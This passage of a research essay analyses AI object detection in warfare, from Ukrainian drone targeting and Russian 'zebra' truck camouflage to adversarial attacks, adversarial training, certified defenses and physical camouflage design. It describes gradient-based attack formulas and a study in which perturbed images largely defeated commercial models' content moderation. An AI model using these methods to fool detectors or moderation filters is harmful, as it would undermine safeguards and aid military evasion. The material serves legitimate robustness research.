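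AI probably doesn't account for most of this. A typical small drone has a pilot watching its video, so adding drones also adds people looking for targets. If both armies switched off every detector, their pilots would still see trucks on open roads. Some attack drones use a model to stay locked on to a target after jamming cuts the pilot's signal, but a person has usually found the target by then.

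AI matters more where there are more images than people can look at. That is true of satellite imagery and recorded drone video, and it would be true at the front if one soldier had to supervise 20 drones. If an army has 100 trained viewers who each watch one live feed, it can watch 100 places. If a detector lets each viewer supervise 20 feeds, the army can watch 2,000 places, provided it has enough drones and the detector rarely misses anything important. Hiders use adversarial attacks to make the detector miss things.

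The war in Ukraine is therefore strong evidence that cheap, persistent sensors help finders, but weak evidence about whether hiders can fool AI. Most hiding there has been from human eyes, and a printed pattern that confuses a detector won't confuse a pilot. As armies replace human viewers with models to save staff, they will be able to watch more ground, but they will also give hiders a new weakness to exploit.

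### Early or wrong?

The main objection to this case is that experts have predicted a transparent battlefield before, and it didn't arrive. One reply is that they made those predictions before the necessary sensors were available. Fetter and Sankaran compare France's early SPOT satellites, which cost $200 million each to build and could make out details about 10 meters across, with SkySats, which cost less than $5 million each and can make out details half a meter across. The world put about 100 satellites a year into orbit between 2000 and 2010, and more than 2,800 in 2023. With thousands of cheap satellites, the forecast might now come true.

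Somebody could have given this reply at any time in the past 30 years, since sensors were improving throughout, yet surprise attacks have continued. In August 2024, Ukraine sent thousands of troops into Russia's Kursk region, across a border that Russia had good reason to watch, and caught the defenders unprepared. A finder can see vehicles gathering and still misjudge their purpose.

Finders have a better reply. They don't need to see everything, because hiding limits what an enemy can do, and this helps finders even when they find no one. A missile launcher that stays in a tunnel is hard to destroy, but it has to come out to fire. An army that can move only in groups of three will struggle to mass enough troops for a breakthrough.

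That reply holds for ordinary war but not for the disarming strike that worries Lieber and Press. If a country has 20 mobile launchers and an attacker has an independent 95% chance of finding each one, the attacker will find 19 on average but will find all 20 only 36% of the time. Even with a 99% chance of finding each launcher, the attacker has an 18% risk of missing at least one.

Fetter and Sankaran point out that hiders may avoid practicing with all their countermeasures in peacetime, so an attacker can't be confident that its algorithms for finding targets will work in a war. The attacker can learn from its mistakes and retrain its models during a long conventional conflict, but it probably won't get the chance in the days before a nuclear war.

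## The case that neither side keeps its lead

A finder who can retrain a detector can stop the same attack from working again, and a hider who knows this can change the attack. Some analysts conclude that the side that adapts faster has the advantage only until the other catches up.

Zhang and colleagues hold a version of the view that neither side keeps its lead, although the rest of their study favors finders. They compare military AI to radio and radar in the Second World War, when the Allied and Axis powers kept defeating each other's equipment. They think the most important factor was how quickly a side recognized that the enemy had defeated a device, withdrew it and issued a new one.

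Radar over Germany is an example. In July 1943, British bomber crews attacking Hamburg dropped clouds of foil strips, which filled German radar screens with false echoes. Germany then gave its night fighters a radar with a longer wavelength, which the strips barely affected. Germany kept that lead until July 1944, when a German crew landed one of these fighters in England by mistake. The British examined its radar and began dropping longer strips.

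For AI, Zhang and colleagues estimate that a finder who knew about an attack would need days to weeks to develop a fix and hours to send out the new software. Training people in new procedures would take weeks. They give no typical time for noticing the attack, which depends on luck, how often people spot-check the model's output, and statistical alerts. They say that once the finder has noticed, updating the model against that specific attack is "often trivial". These are rough estimates from 2022, before armies had much experience of such attacks.

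### The zebra trucks

In early 2026, Ukrainian units began sending cheap attack drones after Russian supply trucks far behind the front. Altman (2026), in *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*, interviewed an officer of the First Corps Azov, which says it developed the method. One of its drones is the Hornet, a small American-made aircraft that explodes on its target. It costs $6,000, according to the broadcaster RFE/RL. A standard Hornet can fly about 50 kilometers, but the officer said Azov's modified drones could reach targets up to 250 kilometers away.

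*How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) includes the Ukrainian Defense Ministry's description of AI's role. An operator flies the drone to a chosen area, where the onboard software takes over. The software navigates without GPS by comparing the camera's view with stored satellite images. It then searches the video for military vehicles, marks one it recognizes and steers the final dive. The Azov officer said the drones could do all this without a person, but that the corps leaves the decision to strike to the operator. Because the software does much of the searching, one operator can supervise several drones.

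Russian trucks with unusual paint began appearing online in late May. *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones* (Khomenko) cites a May 30 report of a KamAZ truck painted in black and white stripes. *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) describes a second pattern of leaf-like swirls. Both patterns covered nearly the whole truck, including the tires. Some crews may have just brushed white over the usual dark green. Russian bloggers said the aim was to confuse the Hornet's guidance.

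The stripes on the Russian trucks resemble the "dazzle" paint on First World War warships, which made it hard for submarine crews to judge a ship's speed and heading. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI expert at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that the paint instead pushes the trucks "out of distribution" for a detector, meaning they look unlike the images it was trained on, though a person can still spot them easily. Humphreys said the finder would have to retrain the model on thousands of images of dazzle-painted vehicles, and the Russians could then change the paint, forcing the finder to retrain again.

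Engineers could train a detector to recognize a wider range of trucks, but it might then flag civilian vehicles too. Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that nobody would want a detector for military buses to generalize to school buses. That risk is serious on roads that soldiers and civilians share. But a detector narrow enough to exclude school buses may also miss a military truck in unfamiliar colors.

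Ukrainian officials said they were coping. A spokesperson for Brave1, a Ukrainian military technology program, told RFE/RL that the Russians were "continuously testing new camouflage, and we are continuously adapting too", but wouldn't discuss specifics. In UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026), the commander of a drone regiment promised to hit "these zebras, ostriches, rhinos, whatever they paint themselves as". The Azov officer told Altman that Russia had no effective protection yet and that Ukraine already had "countermeasures for their countermeasures".

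These people have good reasons to sound confident, and neither side has published a measurement of how well the paint worked. A useful test would compare how often the same detector finds striped and plain trucks at the same distances. The fate of a single striped truck wouldn't show whether the paint worked, because a drone operator may have spotted a burnt truck by eye, and a truck that survived may never have had a drone near it. The paint may also have failed from the start against drones with thermal cameras, which detect a warm engine whatever color the hood is. Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) quotes a Russian blogger who doubted that the paint would have any effect on modern algorithms.

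Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, later reported in September that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, and that most of the strikes relied on AI guidance and targeting. So the paint didn't make Ukraine give up on AI, but the figure doesn't show how well the drones did against striped trucks.

The case may also not include even one full turn of the cycle. RFE/RL suggested the swirls might be the next step after the stripes. But Newdick had pictures of both patterns by June 1, only days after the first stripes appeared, which left little time for Ukraine to retrain its models and for Russia to notice and respond. Russian units were more likely trying several designs at once.

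### How quickly a finder can retrain

Collecting thousands of images may be slow, especially when few trucks have the new paint. One minute of drone video at 30 frames a second yields 1,800 images, but a detector needs varied images, and these all show the same truck in much the same light.

Ukrainian companies have tried to make retraining easier. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, based on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers, found that the companies train small models on small datasets instead of building one large model. These run on cheap chips, and engineers can update them quickly. Some of the training images come from social media, where Russian bloggers were posting pictures of the trucks. CSIS also found that the models need a continuous supply of new battlefield data to stay accurate, which suggests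 that the gains from retraining don't last.

The finder might also generate its own training images. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) explores using generative AI to prepare detectors for camouflage. Its training set has only 24 real photographs of each of 15 kinds of military vehicle, none of them camouflaged. If this approach works well, an army could start retraining as soon as it had one good picture of the new paint. The test photographs are ground-level close-ups, though, in which the vehicles are still easy to see and the hard part is telling one model from another. A drone has the different task of finding a small truck from above.

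Retraining worked very well in a laboratory when Zhang and colleagues used it to counter radar reflectors, but in the field it can also cause new errors. Branka Marijan, a researcher quoted by Modern Ghana, warned that a system trained too aggressively on one pattern might flag a logo on a civilian vehicle or something printed on a building.

### A simple model of the cycle

Suppose the hider needs *D* days to devise and apply a new pattern, and starts on the next one as soon as the current one is in use. The finder needs *R* days to notice a pattern, collect images, retrain the detector and update its drones. Each pattern then protects the hider for *R* days.

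If *D* is longer than *R*, the hider has no protection from the day the finder's fix arrives until the next pattern is ready. If *D* is shorter, the next pattern is ready before the fix, and the hider can switch in time. So the hider has cover for about *R* days out of every max(*D*, *R*), where max means whichever is larger. Here is the share of time with cover:

| Finder's time (*R*) | *D* = 6 hours | *D* = 2 weeks | *D* = 2 months |
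|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 100% | 2% | 0.4% |
| 2 weeks | 100% | 100% | 23% |
| 2 months | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When the two sides are equally fast, the hider always has cover, because it can work ahead while the finder can't collect pictures of a pattern that doesn't exist yet. If the hider instead waits until the current pattern fails before starting on the next, it has cover for *R* days out of every *R* + *D*, which is only half the time when the speeds are equal.

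Zhang and colleagues' estimates suggest that how quickly the finder notices a new pattern matters most. Suppose the hider needs 30 days to develop a new pattern and the finder needs 10 days to fix its model and send out the update. If the finder notices the pattern in two days, the hider has cover 40% of the time, but if noticing takes 20 days, the hider always has cover. Software that flags unfamiliar inputs might help the finder notice sooner. Finders could notice the zebra trucks almost immediately because the photographs were on Telegram.

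The model leaves out how long it takes to repaint a fleet. Suppose an army has 2,000 trucks and repaints 50 a day, which takes 40 days. If the finder's fix arrives 14 days after the first striped truck appears, only 700 trucks have the new paint, and they have had it for an average of seven days. That is 4,900 truck-days of cover out of 80,000, or about 6%, while the simple model gives 35%. An army could avoid some of this loss by giving every truck a different pattern, so that learning one would reveal less about the others. Newdick says it isn't clear how hard it would be for a detector to cope with endless variations.

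The model also assumes that every drone gets the fix at once. In practice, an old pattern still works against any drone with old software, which helps the hider. But armies use up attack drones quickly. Ukraine used 10,000 Hornets in three months, or about 110 a day, so drones with old software might not stay in use for long.

### Does going first favor the hider?

If each round begins with the hider fooling the detector, one could argue that this view also favors the hider, but only until the finder retrains. That seems right in a short confrontation, since a hider can hold back a new disguise until the finder has no time left to retrain.

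A supply truck has to survive for months, so evading detection for the first few days is worth much less. The hider's first move can also fail. An army that paints its trucks to fool cameras and then faces thermal sensors has paid for the paint and gained nothing, and it may not find out for some time.

Saying that the hider went first is also somewhat arbitrary. The paint was a response to the Hornets, which had caught Russia unprepared. Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University quoted by Modern Ghana, traces the sequence further back. Drones led armies to invest in jamming, which led developers to build drones that could work without a radio link. The zebra paint was aimed at the software that made this possible. Whether the hider or the finder appears to have succeeded first depends on whether the count starts with the jamming or with the first drones.

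The hider may still have a cost advantage. In August 2023, Russia began putting old tires on the wings of its bombers, probably to confuse missiles that match sensor images against stored ones. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said a year later that tires made it hard for many computer vision models to recognize a plane. Newdick reports that Moore also worried that programmers could spend enormous amounts of time on such problems and gain very little once the next pattern arrived. White paint and old tires cost much less than skilled engineers. But painting thousands of trucks also takes labor, and a finder can copy one software fix to every new drone at almost no cost.

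### When a disguise becomes a beacon

Once the finder knows a pattern, the paint can make a vehicle easier to find. Newdick points out that Ukraine could train drones to search for the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them and a striped truck is almost certainly Russian.

This would solve one of the finder's harder problems, which is telling military trucks from other trucks. If 200 trucks use a road each day and 20 are military, a detector that recognizes trucks but can't tell the two kinds apart will be right in only about one in 10 of its reports. If the army paints stripes on its 20 trucks, a detector for stripes could be right nearly every time, because the stripes would mark the trucks as military.

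In a made-up example, a green truck has a 2% chance of being hit on any given day. Fresh stripes cut this to 1%, but once the finder retrains, they raise it to 4%. If the army changes the pattern every 30 days and the finder takes 14 days to retrain, the average daily risk is (14 × 1% + 16 × 4%) ÷ 30, or 2.6%, which is higher than if the trucks had stayed green. With these numbers, the paint helps only if the finder takes more than 20 days to retrain. The army could make the stripes less useful to the finder by also painting them on wrecks, which would then serve as decoys.

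An inconspicuous disguise avoids most of this risk. Khomenko's *Russian Military Hides Supply Trucks as Civilian Vehicles to Evade Ukrainian Drones* relays a June 8 report of a military Ural truck in northern Crimea, repainted and modified to resemble a commercial dump truck. The driver wore civilian clothes. Russian forces were also reportedly moving fuel in ordinary passenger cars.

Retraining does little against a military vehicle disguised as a dump truck, because a detector that learned to report dump trucks would report the real ones too. The Soviet plan to put missile launchers inside ordinary-looking semi-trucks posed the same problem. The hider might keep its lead as long as the finder was unwilling to attack civilian vehicles. The disguise in Crimea was flawed, because the truck still had its military license plates, which a person at the roadside could read but a drone overhead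 probably couldn't.

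## Can a detector be made to withstand inputs designed against it?

A finder who has to retrain a detector after every new paint job lags behind the hider. A detector that already withstood whatever the hider computed would be much better. Researchers have tried to build one for more than a decade, mostly working on image classifiers, which are simpler than detectors. They have made real progress against very small changes to an image, but much less against the large changes that anyone can make with paint.

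### Why small changes add up

Suppose a simple model takes in 10,000 brightness values, each between 0 and 1. It multiplies each by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, adds the results and reports a truck if the total is above zero. One picture of a truck scores 1.

The hider now changes every value by 0.02, about five shades on the usual scale of 0 to 255, lowering those with a positive weight and raising those with a negative weight. Each change lowers the score by only 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, but 10,000 of them lower it by 2. The score falls from 1 to −1, and the model no longer reports a truck.

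Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the score by about 0.02, a hundredth as much. So a model can work well on grainy pictures and still fail on one that looks clean.

Real networks are more complicated, but over short distances many of them behave roughly like this one. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, add a geometric explanation based on small color images, each made of 3,072 numbers. Real photographs of cats differ in only about 20 independent ways, while the images that an ordinary network confidently labeled "cat" differed in about 3,060, and most of those images looked like noise to a person. The images labeled "cat" therefore fill nearly the whole space of possible images, so a picture of a dog or an airplane is probably very close to one of them.

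Among 18 networks, those with smaller regions were harder to fool. This is a correlation, and the argument that large regions cause the weakness relies on a simplified geometric model.

### How an attacker computes the change

Developers train a model by adjusting its weights to lower its loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to raise the loss. Let *x* be the image, *y* its correct label, *f* the model, *L* the loss and δ the change. The attacker's problem is:

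maximize *L*(*f*(*x* + δ), *y*), where no value in δ is larger than ε

The bound ε keeps the change small. On small test images, researchers usually set it at 8 shades out of 255.

The quickest attack takes one step. The attacker computes the gradient, which gives the direction in which each pixel value should move to raise the loss, and moves every value by the full ε:

δ = ε × sign(gradient of *L*)

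For the simple truck model, this is the best possible attack. In a real network, the gradient changes as the image changes, so a stronger attack takes many small steps of size α. It recomputes the gradient each time and trims any value that has gone past the bound:

new δ = trim(old δ + α × sign(gradient of *L* at *x* + old δ))

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) used 10 steps of 2 shades each when training their models.

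The same method works on detectors if the attacker lowers the scores of the boxes around an object. Images made to fool one detector can also fool others. In *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (2024), images computed on one version of the YOLOv8 detector cut a smaller version's accuracy score from 33.3 to 2.9 out of 100, and cut the score of a detector with a quite different design from 32.5 to 8.6.

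### Training on attacks

The most successful defense is adversarial training, in which developers attack the model while they train it. For each batch of training images, they compute the most harmful changes they can find, then adjust the weights so that the model gets the altered images right. Formally, they look for weights θ that solve:

minimize over θ the average of [ maximum over δ of *L*(*f*θ(*x* + δ), *y*) ]

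The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimum is ordinary training. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it with the many-step attack. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training step with a 10-step attack takes nine times as much computation as a normal one.

Researchers measure the result as robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly when an attacker with full knowledge of the model may change each pixel value by up to ε. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests models with a standard set of four attacks. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in 10 categories, an ordinary model classifies 94.8% of unaltered images correctly and 0% of attacked ones. An adversarially trained model from 2018 gets 44% of attacked images right. The leaderboard's top model, from Bartoldson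 and colleagues, gets 73.7%.

*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports slightly higher scores with another type of network. For ImageNet, which has larger pictures and 1,000 categories, the best result is from *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), which trained a billion-parameter model on a billion images.

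| Test images | Largest change allowed | Best robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | 8 shades | 75.0% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 8 shades | 44.1% |
| ImageNet (1,000 categories) | 4 shades | 71.0% |

These scores are far above zero, but they would still worry anyone guarding something valuable. The leaderboard's top model correctly classifies 93.7% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, and the attacks make it misclassify about one in five of those.

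More computing power alone probably won't close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to many training runs and predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%. With 2024 methods, matching human accuracy would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips then available. In a small test, people also got about 10% of the attacked images wrong, because the attack had changed these tiny pictures so much that the original label no longer fit. Part of the remaining gap therefore comes from faulty test images.

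Adversarial training also makes models less accurate on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones. The robust models were on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary models of the same or a similar design, depending on the benchmark, and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet.

The ImageNet averages give a rough estimate of when robust training is worth the loss of accuracy on ordinary images. The robust models classified 73.1% of ordinary images and 46.7% of attacked ones correctly. Ordinary models of the same designs would get about 81.6% and close to 0%. Robust training therefore raises overall accuracy only if attackers alter more than about 15% of the images. Hiders will never alter that many in a search for 10 launchers in 100,000 tiles. But the few tiles they do alter are the ones the finder most wants to get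 right, so the finder may accept lower overall accuracy, including more false alarms, to catch them.

Researchers have started to apply the method to detectors. *PBCAT* (2025) trains them to withstand adversarial patches, and *ARMOR* (2026) does the same for detectors that find cars in aerial images, a task with few training examples.

### Defenses with a guarantee

High robust accuracy means only that the attacks researchers tried have failed. A certified defense comes with a mathematical proof that no change to the input below a certain size can alter the model's answer, including changes from attacks nobody has invented yet.

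The best-known method for large networks is randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The finder makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them and takes the most common answer. A small change to the image barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so the share of copies that get each answer can't shift by much.

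If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning answer gets at least a share *p* of the votes, no change smaller than this radius can alter the winner:

*R* = σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Here Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share *p* of the area to its left. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared values. For σ = 0.5 and a 99% vote, *R* is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16, and it falls to zero as the vote approaches 50%. More noise increases the radius for a given vote, but it also makes the images harder to recognize, which lowers the vote.

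On ImageNet, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter could guarantee a correct answer for 49% of test images against any change with a Euclidean norm below 0.5, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. An ImageNet picture has about 150,000 values, so a change of 0.5 spread evenly over all of them moves each by only a third of one step on the usual 0-to-255 scale.

The guarantee also takes a lot of computation. Certifying one image took 100,000 noisy copies, so certifying 100,000 satellite tiles the same way would require running the model 10 billion times. Other methods can prove robustness against the 8-shade changes used on CIFAR-10, but the one provably robust model on RobustBench's list, from 2020, has a guarantee for only 32% of images and classifies 45% of unaltered images correctly.

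### Why so many defenses fell

Most defenses have no proof of robustness, and their inventors have often tested them against existing attacks rather than attacks adapted to the defense. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye et al., 2018) argues that researchers should settle every detail of a defense and then use everything they know about it to attack it.

It also recommends counting an image as misclassified if any attack succeeds on it. Suppose three attacks each fool a model on a separate 20% of images. Averaging the results gives an accuracy of 80%, but an attacker who tries all three attacks on every image reduces accuracy to 40%.

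Many broken defenses had made the gradient useless without making the model more reliable. For example, a defense might round every brightness value to the nearest 10 before passing it to the model. Values of 123 and 123.1 both become 120, so a tiny change has no effect and the gradient is zero. An attack that follows the gradient fails, and the defense looks perfect. But raising the value to 126 changes the model's input to 130. The attacker can compute the gradient as if the rounding weren't there, then apply the result to the real model.

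Re-tests of published defenses have mostly gone badly for the defenders:

- In 2017, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* bypassed all 10 of the methods it examined for spotting adversarial images.
- In 2018, *Obfuscated Gradients* examined nine defenses accepted at a leading conference. Seven had the gradient problem, and of those, six fell completely and one partly.
- In 2020, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, got around 13 more, even though the inventors had tried to test them with adaptive attacks.

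The 2020 result is the most discouraging because those inventors knew about the earlier failures. Tramèr and colleagues found that no single strategy would have broken all 13 defenses, and concluded that a person has to tailor the attack to each one. A standard test suite can therefore miss weaknesses. MeanSparse, a model on RobustBench, scored 75.3% against the standard attacks, which would have put it first, but an attack adapted to its unusual component lowered its score to 73.1%. Another model fell from 71.3% to 64.2% when researchers attacked it with images computed on the model it was built from.

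These counts don't give a failure rate for defenses in general, since researchers chose which ones to re-test. Adversarial training has held up much better than most defenses, and the 2018 model that still scores 44% is an example. The attackers in these studies also knew everything about the defense. A defense they broke may still stop a hider who knows much less, but a finder who relies on this needs to keep the defense secret.

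### Is it easier to reject altered images?

A finder might not need to classify an altered image correctly if a filter can recognize the tampering and send the image to a person. But detecting altered images and classifying them correctly are closely related problems. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that anyone with a filter that works against changes up to size ε can use it to build a classifier that withstands changes up to ε/2.

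The proof is short. Suppose a finder has a classifier and a filter with the following property. The filter accepts normal images, and for any change up to ε, either the filter rejects the altered image or the classifier still gets it right. Now an image arrives that an attacker has changed by up to ε/2. The finder can recover the right label like this:

1. Search all the images within ε/2 of the one that arrived for one that the filter accepts. There must be at least one, because the original is in that range.
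2. Give that image to the classifier. It is at most ε/2 from the image that arrived, which is at most ε/2 from the original, so it is at most ε from the original.
3. Use the classifier's answer. The filter accepted the image and it is within ε of the original, so the answer must be right.

Nobody could run this search in practice, because for a CIFAR-10 image and an ε of 8 shades, it could involve about 10²⁹³¹ candidates. But the proof is useful for checking claims. Anyone who claims that a filter works against 80% of attacks at 8 shades is also claiming that the same training data could produce a classifier that is 80% robust at 4 shades, even if that classifier would be impossibly slow. Tramèr applied this check to 14 published filters. For 12 of them, the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed, so the claims were probably wrong.

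The theorem leaves open the possibility of a fast filter even if every equally robust classifier is slow, which is why the title includes "nearly". But it means that a finder should distrust a filter that seems to solve the whole problem.

### Changes larger than the bound

Nearly all of these results concern deliberately tiny changes. Researchers chose small bounds because they are easy to define and because a small change shouldn't alter the right answer, but a hider doesn't have to keep to them. White paint might raise the brightness of a dark green truck from 60 to 220, a change 20 times the CIFAR-10 bound. Netting changes the truck's outline, and a shed around the truck hides it completely.

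The certified radius is no better in this respect. Suppose a hider covers 5% of an ImageNet picture with a square, 50 pixels on each side, that changes every value inside it by half the brightness range. The total change is about 43, or 87 times the radius of 0.5. The guarantee still holds for changes within the radius, but it doesn't cover this one.

A model that withstands small changes might still have learned to classify images more as people do, which would help with larger changes. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this with four robust ImageNet classifiers in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They used an image generator to search for pictures on which two classifiers confidently disagreed, such as one labeled a garbage truck by one classifier and a military plane by the other. They made 1,008 such pictures and asked 60 people to choose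 between the two labels.

The majority view of other participants predicted a person's choice about 86% of the time. The four classifiers predicted it 49–51% of the time, no better than chance. Their average had to be 50%, because when two classifiers disagree, a person can side with only one of them. The more informative result is that the most robust classifier did no better than the least robust, even though its robust accuracy was 62% compared with 42%.

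Seventeen other robust models, which Reznik and colleagues had not used to make the pictures, give a fairer comparison. Their answers matched people's answers 67% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81% of the time. Robust training doesn't seem to make a model judge strange images the way people do, though these models matched people more often than chance would predict.

A finder can still train on larger changes that it expects, such as stripes or known types of netting. This is useful but, like the retraining that Ukraine has had to do, it offers no guarantee, because the finder has to think of the disguise before the hider uses it.

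### Flagging what looks unfamiliar

If the finder can't anticipate every disguise, it could still try to detect when an input is out of distribution. The simplest method, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed in 2016, is to flag any input on which the model has low confidence. Other methods compare the model's internal response to an image with its responses to training images, and flag the image if the distance is large.

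A detector's confidence alone is not a reliable sign that it is right. The confidence of the US Air Force's missile recognizer stayed high even when it was usually wrong. Salvatore and colleagues altered random noise until the network classified it as a cat with more than 90% confidence. A hider who knows the flagging method can also attack it, as researchers did with the 10 filters in 2017.

Many flagging methods for object detectors assess the boxes that the detector draws, so they can't flag a truck that has no box. The finder would have to check whole tiles for anything odd, and many ordinary tiles contain something odd. If the software flags 5% of ordinary tiles, a search of 100,000 such tiles will send 5,000 to a person unnecessarily.

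Flagging may work better as a warning that hiders have changed their methods. If a road carries 200 trucks a day, 20 of them military, and software flags 5% of familiar trucks, it will produce about 10 flags on a normal day. If the army then paints its 20 trucks in a new pattern and the software flags 80% of those, the daily count will rise to about 25. The count normally varies by only about three either way, so the finder would notice the change at once and could start retraining sooner, even though it couldn't trust any single flag.

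It wouldn't help against a military truck disguised as a dump truck, which looks familiar.

### Are the newest models harder to fool?

The large vision-language models of 2025 and 2026, which answer questions about pictures in ordinary language, were trained on far more images than older classifiers, and they seem to resist old attacks better. In *On Success and Simplicity* (2026), an existing attack fooled two small models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series about 69% of the time, but two from the GPT-5 series only 33% and 47% of the time.

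New attacks soon offset gains in robustness. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 10 leading commercial models, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1. They altered pictures slightly to make the models describe a different scene. An attack counted as a success if the model's description was close enough to that of the intended scene. An attack from 2025 succeeded 36% of the time on average, and their new one 77%. For both attacks, they computed the alterations on the same three public models, without access to the commercial ones.

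The allowed change was 16 shades, twice the usual bound for CIFAR-10. With a limit of 8 shades, the new attack's success rate on six of the models fell from 81% to 48%. The companies have since released newer models, so these rates may already be out of date, but the newer models are untested and aren't necessarily safer.

Giving a model more time to think didn't reliably help, probably because the model reasons about what it has already misperceived. The attack succeeded 64% of the time against GPT-5.5 with no reasoning and 70% of the time with a high level of reasoning. The attack also worked on content moderation, where the hider is the person uploading a forbidden picture. It reduced the share of unsafe images caught from 76% to 9% for GPT-5.5 and from 66% to 1% for Claude Opus 4.8.

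Attackers can still succeed with old methods. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) altered photographs of 10 celebrities using techniques about a decade old. Four leading models failed to name the right person in 84–96% of tests, but named the attacker's chosen person in only 22–54%. Hiding someone's identity was therefore much easier than faking a particular one. Pictures with prominent writing were harder to attack, apparently because the models could read the text.

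All these attackers edited the image file. Someone who uploads a picture can do that, but someone hiding a truck can change only the truck, because the finder takes the picture. Large models may well be harder to fool with paint than small ones, because their training images include more odd-looking vehicles and so should cover more disguises, but these experiments didn't test that. Even if it is true, it would help an analyst who searches satellite images with a model in a data center more than it would help a cheap attack drone, which can run only a small model.

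## Does camouflage against detectors work outside the laboratory?

The image of a pattern painted on a truck has to pass through air, a lens and the camera's software before it reaches the detector. Some printed patterns still work under these conditions, mostly at a range of a few meters and against a detector that the designer had a copy of. They have usually done much worse from farther away or against a commercial product.

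### What happens to a printed pattern

According to *AdvScene* (2026), a paper on how to test adversarial patches, a patch must still work after it is printed and captured by a camera, despite sensor noise and changes in viewpoint, distance and light.

Distance matters because a pattern covers fewer pixels when the camera is farther away. Suppose a drone camera looks straight down with an 80-degree field of view and records 1,920 pixels across. A board one meter wide would be about 38 pixels wide in the picture from 30 meters up, and nine or ten from 120 meters. Many detectors also shrink the picture before analyzing it. If it were shrunk to 640 pixels across, the board would be about 13 pixels wide from 30 meters and three from 120 meters. Each pixel records the average color of the area it covers, so a fine black-and-white checkerboard turns gray.

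Viewing a camouflage pattern from an angle squashes it and hides part of it. If the pattern is on cloth, folds distort it too. Cameras also sharpen, recolor and compress what they record. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) cites research showing that a change of camera can strongly affect an attack.

Printers also can't reproduce every color a computer picks, and a pattern's effect can depend heavily on its colors. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), from the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, describes patterns that look like military splinter camouflage, made by software that can move the patches of color but must use a fixed set of colors. On computer-generated people, one such pattern cut a detector's accuracy score to 0.26, compared with 0.70 for a random pattern in the same colors.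 Repainting the optimized shapes in a different set of colors removed most of the effect, so an army with a good forest pattern couldn't simply reprint it in desert colors. Mud and fading might also weaken the effect, but the researchers tested no real cloth and don't claim that the pattern hides anyone in the physical world.

### Designing for conditions nobody can predict

Designers deal with all this variation by averaging over it. Athalye and colleagues used the method, called expectation over transformation, to make the turtle that a classifier took for a rifle. For a vehicle, it works roughly like this:

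1. Pick a random camera angle, distance, light and background.
2. Render a 3D model of the vehicle, with the current pattern on it, under those conditions.
3. Run the detector on the image and record its confidence that a vehicle is there.
4. Use the gradient to adjust the pattern so that this confidence falls.
5. Repeat many thousands of times with new conditions.

In symbols, let *T* be the pattern, *c* a set of conditions drawn from a range *C*, *R*(*T*, *c*) the rendered image and *s* the detector's confidence in the target. The designer's problem is:

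minimize over *T* the value of E[ *s*(*R*(*T*, *c*)) ], with *c* drawn from *C*

E stands for the expected value, which is the average over all the conditions weighted by how often they come up. Designers usually add two penalties:

E[ *s*(*R*(*T*, *c*)) ] + δ × NPS(*T*) + γ × TV(*T*)

NPS, the non-printability score, is high when the pattern contains colors that a printer can't reproduce. TV, or total variation, adds up the color differences between neighboring points, so it penalizes fine speckle that a camera would blur. The weights δ and γ set how much each penalty counts. Woo and Lee used 0.01 and 2.5.

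Camouflage works much better when it is designed for a range of distances, at least in simulation. In *VFACamou*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) computed clothing patterns meant to defeat detectors on drones. When they varied the size of the person in the training images, the pattern hid the person from a detector called Faster R-CNN 93% of the time, compared with 59% without that variation.

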